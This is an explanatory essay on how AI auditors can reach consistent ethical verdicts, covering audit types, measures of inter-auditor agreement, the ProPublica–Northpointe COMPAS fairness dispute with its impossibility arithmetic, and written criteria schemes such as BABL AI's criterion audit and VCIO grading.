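# How auditors of AI systems can agree on ethical norms and standards across different cases

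## What AI auditors do and what it means for them to agree

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, in a structured way against stated norms such as fairness, safety and respect for users, and reports a conclusion. Some companies commission audits of their own products, some laws require them, and journalists and academics carry them out uninvited. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the practice to financial auditing, which took its modern form in 1844 when the British Parliament made company directors give investors audited accounts, and to the workplace safety audits that grew out of the Industrial Revolution. AI auditing also has roots in field experiments in which social scientists send employers near-identical résumés under different names and count the replies. People rely on audits because they cannot inspect the system themselves, and that reliance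 makes sense only if another competent auditor would have reached roughly the same conclusion.

Auditors often reach different verdicts on the same system. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and judged the program biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected the charge "unequivocally", in the words of equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because about 60% of the people with one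 went on to reoffend, whatever their race. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, three researchers from outside the company, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

ProPublica had also reported the 60% figure. The two sides had the same numbers but disagreed about which of them would be evidence of bias.

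### Kinds of audit

Whether ProPublica's work was an audit depends on the definition. The conventional definition comes from the international standards body ISO, whose *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe a "systematic, independent and documented process" of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. Definitions written for AI also require the criteria to exist before the examination starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. Its auditors would evaluate a company against standards and also verify the company's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

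Auditors also differ in their relation to the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices they examine. In ISO's scheme, a company that examines itself carries out a first-party audit, a customer that examines a supplier a second-party audit, and an independent certifier or regulator a third-party audit. Writers on AI use these terms differently. If a developer pays an accounting firm to certify its model, ISO would class the work as a third-party audit, but *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as second-party because the firm has a contract with the developer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the firm an external auditor and keep "third-party" for those the auditee has not hired, including journalists. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that, by convention, scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits does not count as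 an audit, however useful it is.

The term "third-party audit" is most practical when used broadly, for any audit by a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it. Who pays for the audit is a separate but serious question. Mökander observes that audit firms aim to produce comfort while activist researchers aim to expose injustice, so the two are unlikely to always report the same thing.

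Auditors also differ in what they examine. Some test only the model, feeding it inputs and checking the outputs for errors or disparities, sometimes without the developer's cooperation. Others also examine the organisation, including its records, its security and how its managers decide that a product is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues favour the wider scope because a verdict on one component can mislead about the whole. For example, a company may test its model thoroughly and still let somebody steal it. The narrower scope is more common in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI addressed the model and only 3% the full system. It also reviews 58 publications on auditing AI beyond the model. Nearly two-thirds of them proposed an approach instead of applying an existing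 one, so few auditors in this area can be following the same procedure. If one auditor passes the model and another fails the organisation, their verdicts are compatible because they examined different things.

Audits also differ in the source of their norms. In Mökander's terms, a technical audit measures properties such as accuracy and robustness against a specification, a legal audit checks compliance with the law, and an ethical audit applies principles that the law may not impose. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as concerned with what ought to happen "over and above the existing regulation". In 2021, for example, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to audit whether its use of AI matched its own published principles. In practice, one audit can fit more than one category. New York City requires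 employers to obtain a bias audit, which compares how an automated hiring tool treats demographic groups. The audit is a legal requirement, but it uses statistical methods and addresses an ethical concern.

### From a norm to a verdict

An auditor might apply the norm "do not disadvantage a group without good reason" to a company's automated tool for screening job applicants. The norm is too loose to test in that form, so the auditor needs a criterion, a single requirement precise enough to be found met or not met. One possible criterion is that the tool advances women at close to the rate at which it advances men. The auditor then needs a metric to compare those rates. A common one is the impact ratio, the selection rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful group. If 400 men and 200 women apply and the tool advances 100 of the men and 42 of the women, the rates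 are 25% and 21%, and the ratio is 0.84. The auditor also needs a threshold, such as 0.80, below which the tool fails, and evidence that these 600 applications fairly represent the tool in use. The auditor can reach a verdict only with all of these, and in this example the tool passes because 0.84 is above 0.80.

Two auditors can agree on every step up to a certain point and disagree on the next. ProPublica and Northpointe shared a norm against racial bias but disagreed on the criterion. ProPublica held that people who will not reoffend should have the same risk of a high score whatever their race, while Northpointe held that a high score should carry the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the person's race. In the hiring case, an auditor might accept the criterion and the metric but set the threshold at 0.90, and the tool would fail.

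Auditors can agree on the wording of a criterion and still apply it differently. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a study of AI companions that store observations about themselves. Two people given the same instructions read 100 pairs of these observations and judged whether the newer one in each pair added anything. They agreed on 58 of the pairs.

Auditors also disagree about which evidence to use. Cen and Alur show that the New York law and the city's rules still leave auditors a lot of discretion. The auditor works from records of the tool's past use but may use test data if there are too few records. The auditor can build that data in several ways, which may lead to very different results. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

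Auditors can also disagree about the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps an initial presumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. In the hiring example, the sample is small, and the data are compatible with a true impact ratio anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.10 (a 90% confidence interval). An auditor who presumes the tool is fair, and fails it only on strong evidence that the true ratio is below 0.80, will pass it, but an auditor who presumes it is unfair until the data show a ratio above 0.80 cannot. The two auditors share a norm, a criterion, a metric, a threshold and a dataset, but disagree about whether it is worse to condemn a fair tool or clear an unfair one. Further analysis of the 600 applications will not settle that disagreement.

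### Agreement, consistency and validity

ISO's guidelines are meant to help auditors working independently "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". This phrase covers both reliability and consistency across cases, and either can exist without the other. Reliability is how far different auditors agree on the same case, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Consistency across cases concerns a single auditor, who should treat similar systems alike.

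If one auditor requires every hiring tool to score at least 0.90 and another requires 0.80, each is consistent, but they will disagree about every tool that scores in between. Two auditors can also agree on every case they share but be inconsistent over time. For example, both may become stricter after a scandal and fail a tool in October that is equivalent to one they passed in March. Consistency is harder to check than agreement because someone must first decide which cases are alike. A gap of four percentage points in selection rates may deserve a different verdict for a training course than for a kidney transplant.

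A verdict is valid if it captures what the norm is about, and auditors can agree on a verdict that does not. Even auditors who disagree can share a mistake. ProPublica and Northpointe argued over a dataset that both accepted but that was partly wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a mistake in how ProPublica had processed the records and puts the share of defendants who reoffended within two years at 36.2%, against 45.1% in the original. The mistake also distorted the predictive values, the kind of figure on which Northpointe's defence rested, but had little effect on the false positive rates that ProPublica had stressed.

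It is also easy to make an audit more reliable but less valid. If auditors check whether the company has a written fairness policy instead of whether the tool disadvantages women, almost any two of them will agree, but they will have learned very little about the tool.

### Putting a number on agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two assessors give the same answer. It is misleading when most answers are the same, because the assessors will often agree by chance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, gives an example. If one system detects 80% of the errors of some kind and another detects 91%, they will agree on about 75% of those errors even if their detections are independent.

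Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *CUAAudit* (2026), which compares AI models as judges of whether software agents have completed their tasks, uses the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate to expect if the two assessors judged independently, each with the same overall pass rate as before. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the assessors achieved. Suppose that auditors A and B each examine the same 100 systems:

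| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 85 of the 100 systems, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance alone, both would pass 0.88 × 0.87 of the systems and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13, so pₑ is about 0.78. Kappa is then 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.31. The weak agreement is easier to see in the failures. At least one auditor failed 20 of the systems, but both failed only 5, so the result for a doubtful system depends heavily on which auditor the developer chooses.

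A similar rate of agreement can produce a very different kappa in another study. In *Arya Forge* (2026), two AI reviewers running on the same model checked 200 records of financial training data. They agreed on whether evidence supported each record 84.0% of the time, slightly less than A and B, but kappa was 0.698. Their answers were more evenly spread across the categories, so chance agreement works out at only about 47%. *Where the Evidence Lives* had an automated judge rate 398 pairs of observations twice, once with instructions in Japanese and once in English. The judge marked 5.8% of the pairs as redundant with the Japanese instructions and 0.3% with the English. Kappa was only 0.08, although these rates imply that the two runs agreed on about 94% of pairs, nearly all of them "not redundant".

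This sensitivity to lopsided verdicts is a drawback when almost every system passes, because a few disputed cases can then lower kappa sharply. Kappa is therefore best read alongside the raw table. A low kappa also doesn't show why the auditors disagreed. *CUAAudit* lists several possible causes, including criteria that can be interpreted in more than one way and auditors who make different unstated assumptions.

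Kappa suits verdicts in categories. When auditors give scores, researchers tend to use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the systems rather than from differences between the auditors or random error. Suppose auditor A scores three systems 4, 6 and 8, and auditor B scores them 2, 4 and 6. B is always two points harsher, but the ordinary correlation between their scores is still 1. The variance between systems is 4 and the variance between auditors is 2, so the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Some versions leave out constant differences between auditors and would give 1 here, so it matters which version a study reports.

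Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of assessors, even when some have skipped cases. It also works with ordered or numerical ratings, where it can treat small differences as less serious than large ones. For the 100 systems above, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa. On all three measures, 1 is perfect agreement and a value near 0 is about what chance would give. As *Arya Forge* notes beside its own figures, "agreement is not accuracy", so none of the three measures validity.

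People who want AI auditors to reach comparable verdicts disagree about how to achieve this. Some want every auditor to apply the same published requirements, written precisely enough to leave little to interpretation. Others, including Mökander and Floridi, favour judgement in context. They see ethics as a guide to asking the right questions about each system, not a list of answers, and expect those questions to make verdicts comparable. A third group would have auditors check whether developers' claims are true and give each result an assurance level, which states how confident they are in it. A fourth would let the people affected by a system set the norms that auditors apply.

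## Why one ethical principle gives different verdicts in different cases

An auditor may be right to pass one AI system and fail another with identical test results, because the systems may affect people differently. A good auditor takes this into account, whatever method they prefer for making verdicts comparable. Different verdicts are justified if the cases differ in an ethically relevant way; otherwise, the auditor has been inconsistent. An outsider may struggle to tell justified variation from inconsistency, because in both situations the auditor has applied one principle and reached two verdicts.

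### Which differences count

The usual test is the maxim "treat like cases alike", which requires the same verdict for two cases that do not differ in any ethically relevant way. An auditor who gives two cases different verdicts must therefore be able to name a relevant difference between them. That difference must also support the verdicts. For example, higher stakes are a reason to be stricter, so they cannot justify a more lenient verdict.

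The maxim "treat like cases alike" gives auditors no guidance until someone specifies which differences are relevant. Any two systems differ somehow, if only in the supplier's name or the date of the audit. No two cases are alike if every difference counts, so no auditor can be inconsistent, whereas every system must get the same verdict if no difference counts. Even a complete list of relevant differences would not determine the right verdict, since an auditor who passes every system never breaks the maxim.

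Under the norm "do not disadvantage a group without good reason", an auditor could pass a film recommender and fail a hospital alert even if both have the same gap in their errors. Suppose the recommender overlooks 10% of the films that men would have enjoyed and 20% of those that women would have enjoyed, while the alert, which warns nurses that a patient is developing sepsis, misses 10% of the men who are and 20% of the women. A viewer can scroll past a poor suggestion, but a patient does not know that an alert was missed, and there are 100 more missed alerts for every 1,000 women with sepsis than for every 1,000 men. The recommender could still break the norm if it also ranked films made by women so low that few viewers saw them, because the film-makers would lose income.

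Suppose two hospitals use alerts with this same gap, and the auditor passes one and fails the other. If the auditor does so only because they trust the first supplier more, the verdicts are inconsistent. If nurses at the first hospital check every patient hourly whatever the alert does, that may justify the different verdicts. Competent auditors could disagree about whether it does, and the maxim would not settle their disagreement.

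An auditor can consistently pass face-matching software for unlocking phones and fail it for police searches, even if its error rate is the same in both. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A phone compares the face in front of it with one stored face, so a stranger who picks it up has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. If the police use the same software to compare a picture of a suspect with a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches from a single search. The phone's owner also chose to use the feature and can type a passcode if it fails. People in the police database may not have agreed to be there, and a false match could lead to an arrest.

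Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, would decide which differences count by looking at what a tool enables people to do or be. That depends on people's surroundings as well as on the tool. A bicycle, in their example, greatly widens a person's opportunities in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but may do nothing for someone who lives in a desert. On this view, the hourly checks at the first hospital are relevant because they change what happens to patients when the alert fails. Auditors could still disagree, because the approach relies on a list of central capabilities that everyone should have up to some threshold, and Ratti and Graves concede that the threshold is unclear.

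According to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), units of a single company may interpret fairness differently because of their region, sector or experience with responsible AI, even under a common corporate policy. Current frameworks rarely address how much of this variation is acceptable, so an auditor who finds two units doing different things has no agreed way to tell whether they have adapted the policy or ignored it.

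### The same words, different requirements

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) read 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the guidelines converged on five: transparency (in 73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The guidelines differed, however, on how to interpret each principle, why it matters, what or whom it applies to and how to implement it.

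The guidelines appear to agree partly because Jobin and colleagues grouped different demands under the same principle. Justice and fairness, for example, included consistency, equality, diversity, access, non-discrimination and the right to challenge a decision. One auditor might take fairness to mean a working appeals process, and another equal error rates. Both would be applying the principle found in 68 documents, but they could give opposite verdicts on the same tool. Calls for transparency were just as varied. Depending on the guideline, transparency meant disclosing a company's source code, its use of data, the limitations of its system or its investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions.

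*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, found much the same. It collected 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles, but only 2% of the documents included practical tools for implementing them. Drawing on an earlier review, it also describes two national documents that treat privacy very differently. A 2018 Chinese white paper allowed AI to gather more information about people than they had consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper argued that people must become aware enough to consent effectively. A company that collects data without meaningful consent could satisfy the Chinese version of the principle and violate the Indian one.

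*From What to How* (2019) called the consensus "fragile" because each set of principles used slightly different terms, so it was hard to be sure they meant the same thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still identifies how to put a principle into practice as the point on which the documents differed.

People can agree on the wording of a principle and still disagree about what it requires, as Mittelstadt (2019) explained in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which people with different political and philosophical beliefs can interpret in conflicting ways, rationally and in good faith. To make such a word testable, someone must first derive a norm for an area of practice and then a requirement for a particular system. Neither step is pure deduction, because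 both depend on the technology, its use and local norms, and both involve an ethical choice. Each step therefore needs its own justification, even when everyone agrees on the principle. In the hiring example, agreeing that the tool should be fair does not show that 0.80 is the right threshold for the impact ratio.

Medicine manages to work with equally abstract principles, which Mittelstadt attributes to four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas company developers owe their main duties to shareholders. The medical profession also has a long history of revising its codes in response to failures. Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents translate its principles into rules for particular cases, so clinicians seldom have to reason from the principles themselves. Finally,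 doctors who break the rules can lose their licences.

Precedents are probably the most important of these for agreement between auditors. An auditor deciding whether an error gap is acceptable has few earlier decisions to consult. Mittelstadt recommended building precedents from case studies of AI products in use. The law has since supplied some of the missing accountability, but not the method. Verma, Padh and Thelisson point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act, which sets out assessments for high-risk systems, treats explainability as essential but gives auditors no specific rules or techniques for judging it.

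Later writers have qualified Mittelstadt's argument. *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* defends the use of medical principles in AI by arguing that they come from a common morality, which applies in every field. People care about their autonomy and about avoiding harm outside the clinic too. This is a good reply to the charge that medical principles are out of place in AI, but it does not show how to get from a principle to a requirement. *Embedded ethics* accepts the contrast with medicine but argues that the problem is less severe for AI used in medicine. That is plausible, because an auditor of a hospital tool can use medicine's aims and precedents, while an auditor of a hiring tool has much less to draw on.

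Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, revisit a dispute from the early 1990s over the principles of medical ethics. One camp thought the principles were useless without an overarching theory to connect them, and another thought people should reason from familiar cases instead. Heuser and colleagues observe that both camps agreed that a reliable judgement on a concrete case takes something more than principles, whether a faculty or a procedure, but they still disagree about what to add.

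### Two assessments of COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS shows how much a verdict can depend on how auditors turn a principle into a measure. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the first assessment. Its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff and kept those of the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the program labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category because Northpointe's own guide for practitioners said supervision agencies took more interest in those scores. It counted people as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, a period also taken from the guide.

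The reporters then sorted the defendants by score and outcome. The results for black and white defendants were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
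| Positive predictive value: share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its verdict on the program's two error rates. The mistakes tended to overstate the danger posed by black defendants and understate the danger posed by white defendants. Northpointe based its verdict on the predictive values, which were close for the two groups and slightly favored black defendants.

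ProPublica and Northpointe could both claim to be treating like cases alike, but they disagreed about which people are alike. ProPublica compared people who went on to behave in the same way, while Northpointe compared people with the same score. In ProPublica's favour, a defendant wrongly labelled dangerous gains nothing from the label being equally accurate for other races. In Northpointe's favour, a judge cannot know who will reoffend and has to rely on the score, so a score that meant different things for different races would mislead the judge.

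Another auditor could have chosen a different measure. ProPublica also took pairs of defendants in which one reoffended and the other did not, and calculated how often COMPAS gave the higher score to the one who reoffended. The figure was 62.3% for black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. By that measure, the program performed almost equally for both groups, though it was mediocre for each.

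Northpointe's criterion also raises a problem when applied to sex. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. An auditor who cleared the program on race because a high score meant the same thing for both groups would have to fault it on sex or name a relevant difference. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

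Many later writers mention only one of the two assessments. Verma and colleagues, for example, write that ProPublica's audit "revealed systemic racial bias". That verdict may be right, but it depends on choosing error rates as the criterion, and a reader who learns of the case this way will not know there was a choice.

### Why both sides could not have what they wanted

The reason Northpointe did not simply build a program that met both criteria is arithmetic. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

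1. In this group, pN people reoffend. The program gives a higher-risk score to all of them except the share it misses, so the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. A share PPV of the people with higher-risk scores reoffend and the rest do not. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives times (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N.

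Putting these together, N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The false positive rate then depends only on the base rate, so the group that reoffends more often must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose two groups of 3,000 people both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend and the program catches 975 of them. For a PPV of 0.6, it must also give higher-risk scores to 650 of the 1,500 who do not reoffend, or 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The program catches 780 of the 1,200 reoffenders and wrongly gives higher-risk scores to 520 of the other 1,800, or 29%. A higher-risk score is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders, but a person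 who does not reoffend is much more likely to get a higher-risk score in the first group.

Conversely, equal error rates can make a higher-risk score less reliable for one group than for the other. If the program instead had a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups, a higher-risk score would be right 68% of the time in the first group and 59% in the second.

A program can equalise false positive rates and positive predictive values between two groups if it lets the false negative rates differ. To bring the second group's false positive rate up to 43% with a positive predictive value of 0.6, the program would have to give higher-risk scores to 97.5% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 65% in the first. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates are the same or the program never gives a higher-risk score to someone who does not reoffend.

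In Broward County, the false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. By the same formula, the rate for white defendants would have been about 27% if they had kept their lower base rate but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore explains most of the gap, but it does not show that the gap was acceptable.

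### What the theorem leaves open

One combination of results is arithmetically impossible, and the auditor chooses among the others. Ratti and Graves quote two philosophers who say that choosing a fairness measure requires "philosophical arguments and considerations" from outside the technical field that supplies the measures.

An auditor can start with how the score is used. Broward County used it mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. A false positive could keep someone in jail who would not have committed a crime, which is a strong reason to compare false positive rates. Suppose the county instead used the same scores to allocate places on a voluntary drug treatment programme. A false positive would do the defendant little harm, while a false negative would deny help to someone at risk. The auditor should then compare false negative rates, which were 48% for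 white defendants and 28% for Black defendants, so using the score would disadvantage white defendants. Predictive values matter more when officials have little other information and need a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

An auditor who chooses a measure must also accept the drawbacks of meeting it. A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants, but it might then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which some people will find worse than the original gap.

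The theorem also takes the base rates as given, although they may be wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe both used data on arrests, not crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference in reoffending and mislabel some of the people counted in both sides' figures. The theorem doesn't determine how large a gap is tolerable, either. When base rates differ, an imperfect program will have some inequality, but a more accurate program can have smaller gaps.

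Auditors could avoid choosing one fairness measure by reporting them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links the idea of holding several fairness criteria together to *anekāntavāda*, an Indian doctrine of many-sidedness. Reporting every measure would have made the COMPAS dispute much easier to follow, but it does not help an auditor who must give a pass-or-fail verdict.

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) accepts that several definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive and considers it naive to wait for philosophers to settle the matter. It would let an organisation adopt any coherent and justifiable set of principles and have auditors check whether the organisation keeps to them. This works for a single audit but makes audits harder to compare. A company that adopts equal predictive values and a competitor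 that adopts equal error rates could both pass, even though each company's program would fail the other's audit. The paper also warns of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does.

### Six sources of variation

Differences in context can justify different verdicts on similar systems. The other five sources of disagreement below can also lead auditors to disagree about the same system in the same use.

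- Context: the purpose of the system, the people who bear its errors and the safeguards around it. An error gap that is tolerable in a film recommender may be unacceptable in a hospital alert.
- Choice of norm: auditors may start from different lists of principles. Heuser and colleagues note that patients' self-determination is central to medical ethics, while AI guidelines give freedom and autonomy much less prominence. The principle appears in only 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read. An auditor of a diagnostic tool could reasonably use either tradition.
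- Weight: auditors with the same norms may rank them differently. Jobin and colleagues point to the conflict between collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their data. A company that does more of one may have to do less of the other.
- Measurement: auditors may define or record the same thing differently. If the program's error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the correction that *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* made to the reoffending rate lowers the predictive value of a higher-risk score from 61% to about 52%. The error rates are more robust because each describes only people with the same outcome, so the mix of outcomes does not affect them.
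- Threshold: auditors may draw the line in different places. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, leaving out the medium ones, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating, instead of about twice as likely.
- Evidence: auditors may see different things. An auditor who can only feed a system inputs and observe its outputs cannot judge, as Cen and Alur point out, what its developers intended or whether they followed best practice. Another auditor with access to the company's records might fail the same system for reasons that no test of its outputs would reveal.

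## The case for written criteria that every auditor applies

Supporters of written criteria want to settle the ethical questions before any audit begins. A legislature, regulator or standards committee would decide what fairness requires of a hiring tool, how to measure it and how large a gap is too large. Auditors would only check whether a given tool complies, so their disagreements about ethics would not affect their verdicts.

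Auditors who apply the same written criterion can agree on a verdict even if the criterion is not the right one. The model is financial auditing, where accounting standards, rather than the auditor, define what counts as revenue. Two auditors who dislike the definition can still agree that a company's accounts follow it. If a published criterion in the COMPAS dispute had required the false positive rates for black and white defendants to be within five percentage points of each other, ProPublica and Northpointe would both have had to fail the program, because the rates were 45% and 23%. Both would have had to pass it under a criterion that instead required predictive values within five points of each other, since those were 63% and 59%.

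Written criteria are also fairer to the company being audited. If it knows the threshold in advance, it can build its tool to meet it, which it can't do when the auditor works out the meaning of fairness during the audit. Written criteria can also address most of the reasons why auditors disagree, by specifying the norm, its weight, the measure, the threshold and the evidence. They can allow for context by setting different thresholds for different uses, as long as the people who write them foresee those uses.

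### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants have long had to audit things other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions, and their profession has rules about which criteria are good enough for the job. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, point AI auditors to the list in ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work. It gives five characteristics of suitable criteria:

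- Relevant: they produce information that helps the report's readers make decisions. The number of staff who have taken an ethics course would tell a rejected loan applicant very little.
- Complete: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. Criteria that covered sex but not race would be incomplete for most readers of a bias audit.
- Reliable: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. "The tool treats applicants appropriately" would not pass this test.
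- Neutral: they do not tilt the result. A supplier that picks the one fairness metric on which its product does well has not chosen a neutral criterion.
- Understandable: readers can tell what the verdict means.

These characteristics can conflict. The criterion "The tool respects applicants' dignity" is relevant, but auditors will apply it in different ways. "The company has published a fairness policy" is very reliable but has little relevance to applicants the tool rejects. ISAE 3000 leaves the balance to the auditor's professional judgement. It also lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or from a recognised body of experts that followed a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. In practice, this means auditors will seldom question the quality of official criteria.

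### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues modelled parts of their framework on financial audit. They all worked for BABL AI, which has used the framework since 2022 to carry out audits under New York's hiring law. They define a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law. A system must meet every criterion to pass. Each criterion must allow the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence that the auditor can obtain. The criteria and at least some of the results must be public, and the auditors must have standardised training and accreditation.

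The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn how it works and how the company uses it.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion and can ask for more documents or for interviews.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching the company's staff repeat a bias calculation.
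4. The auditor publishes a report in a standard format, giving the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

In Lam and colleagues' version, the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the tests. They argue that auditors who run the tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially. Checking is also cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms, although Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Auditors should agree more under this arrangement, since any two would start from the same file. Some of that agreement would mean little, however, because the company decided what went into the file.

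Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under the New York law. Eight concern the statistical comparison of groups, three concern governance (whether somebody at the company is accountable for bias and does the job), and three concern the company's assessment of risks. The law explicitly requires only the statistical comparison. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they thought an auditor could not otherwise judge whether the company had done the comparison properly. For example, if a risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the company's metric takes page position into account. The additions are sensible, but another firm could audit under the same law with only the eight statistical criteria, and its verdict would not mean the same thing as one based on all 14.

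The 14 criteria break down into 38 sub-criteria, and some of these leave the auditor almost nothing to decide. The data must go back no more than a year before the analysis. The company must test for statistical significance with Fisher's exact test if the sample is smaller than 30 and with a two-sample z-test if it is larger. But 12 of the 38 require the company to justify something, such as its choice of dataset or its definition of a positive outcome. The most important of these applies when the impact ratio for a group is below 0.8, and requires the company to justify why the group is disadvantaged. Two auditors could agree that the ratio is 0.74 and still disagree about whether the justification is good enough.

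Lam and colleagues call critical judgement "a fundamental feature" of their method and want better training for the grey areas. Their criteria leave auditors fewer points to disagree on and put those points in writing, which is an improvement on an audit with no agreed procedure. The researchers did not test how often two auditors using the criteria would reach the same verdict.

### From a value to an observable

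The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) starts from values instead of a law. It introduced a scheme called VCIO, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as fairness, and criteria define what would fulfil or violate it. Assessors usually can't see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators as signs of it. Observables are the things they can look up or measure.

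In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) turned the scheme into a detailed specification, VDE SPEC 90012, for the German electrical engineering association VDE. The specification covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Assessors grade each indicator from A to G, a scale VDE (2022) modelled on the energy labels on household appliances.

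One criterion under fairness is that the developer assured fairness during development. Its seven indicators cover matters such as the people affected, the choice of fairness metrics and the trade-offs with other aims. One is whether the developer has committed itself to a definition of fairness. A developer earns an E for having a definition and a D for taking it into account during development. For a C, the developer must apply the definition throughout the system's life and publish it with reasons. For a B, it must also have a process for checking that it keeps to the definition. For an A, it must have written the definition together with the people the system targets and with marginalised groups.

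The assessor then converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, and averages the indicators to get a grade for each criterion and the criteria to get a grade for the value. "Anchor" indicators can override the average for a criterion. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A.

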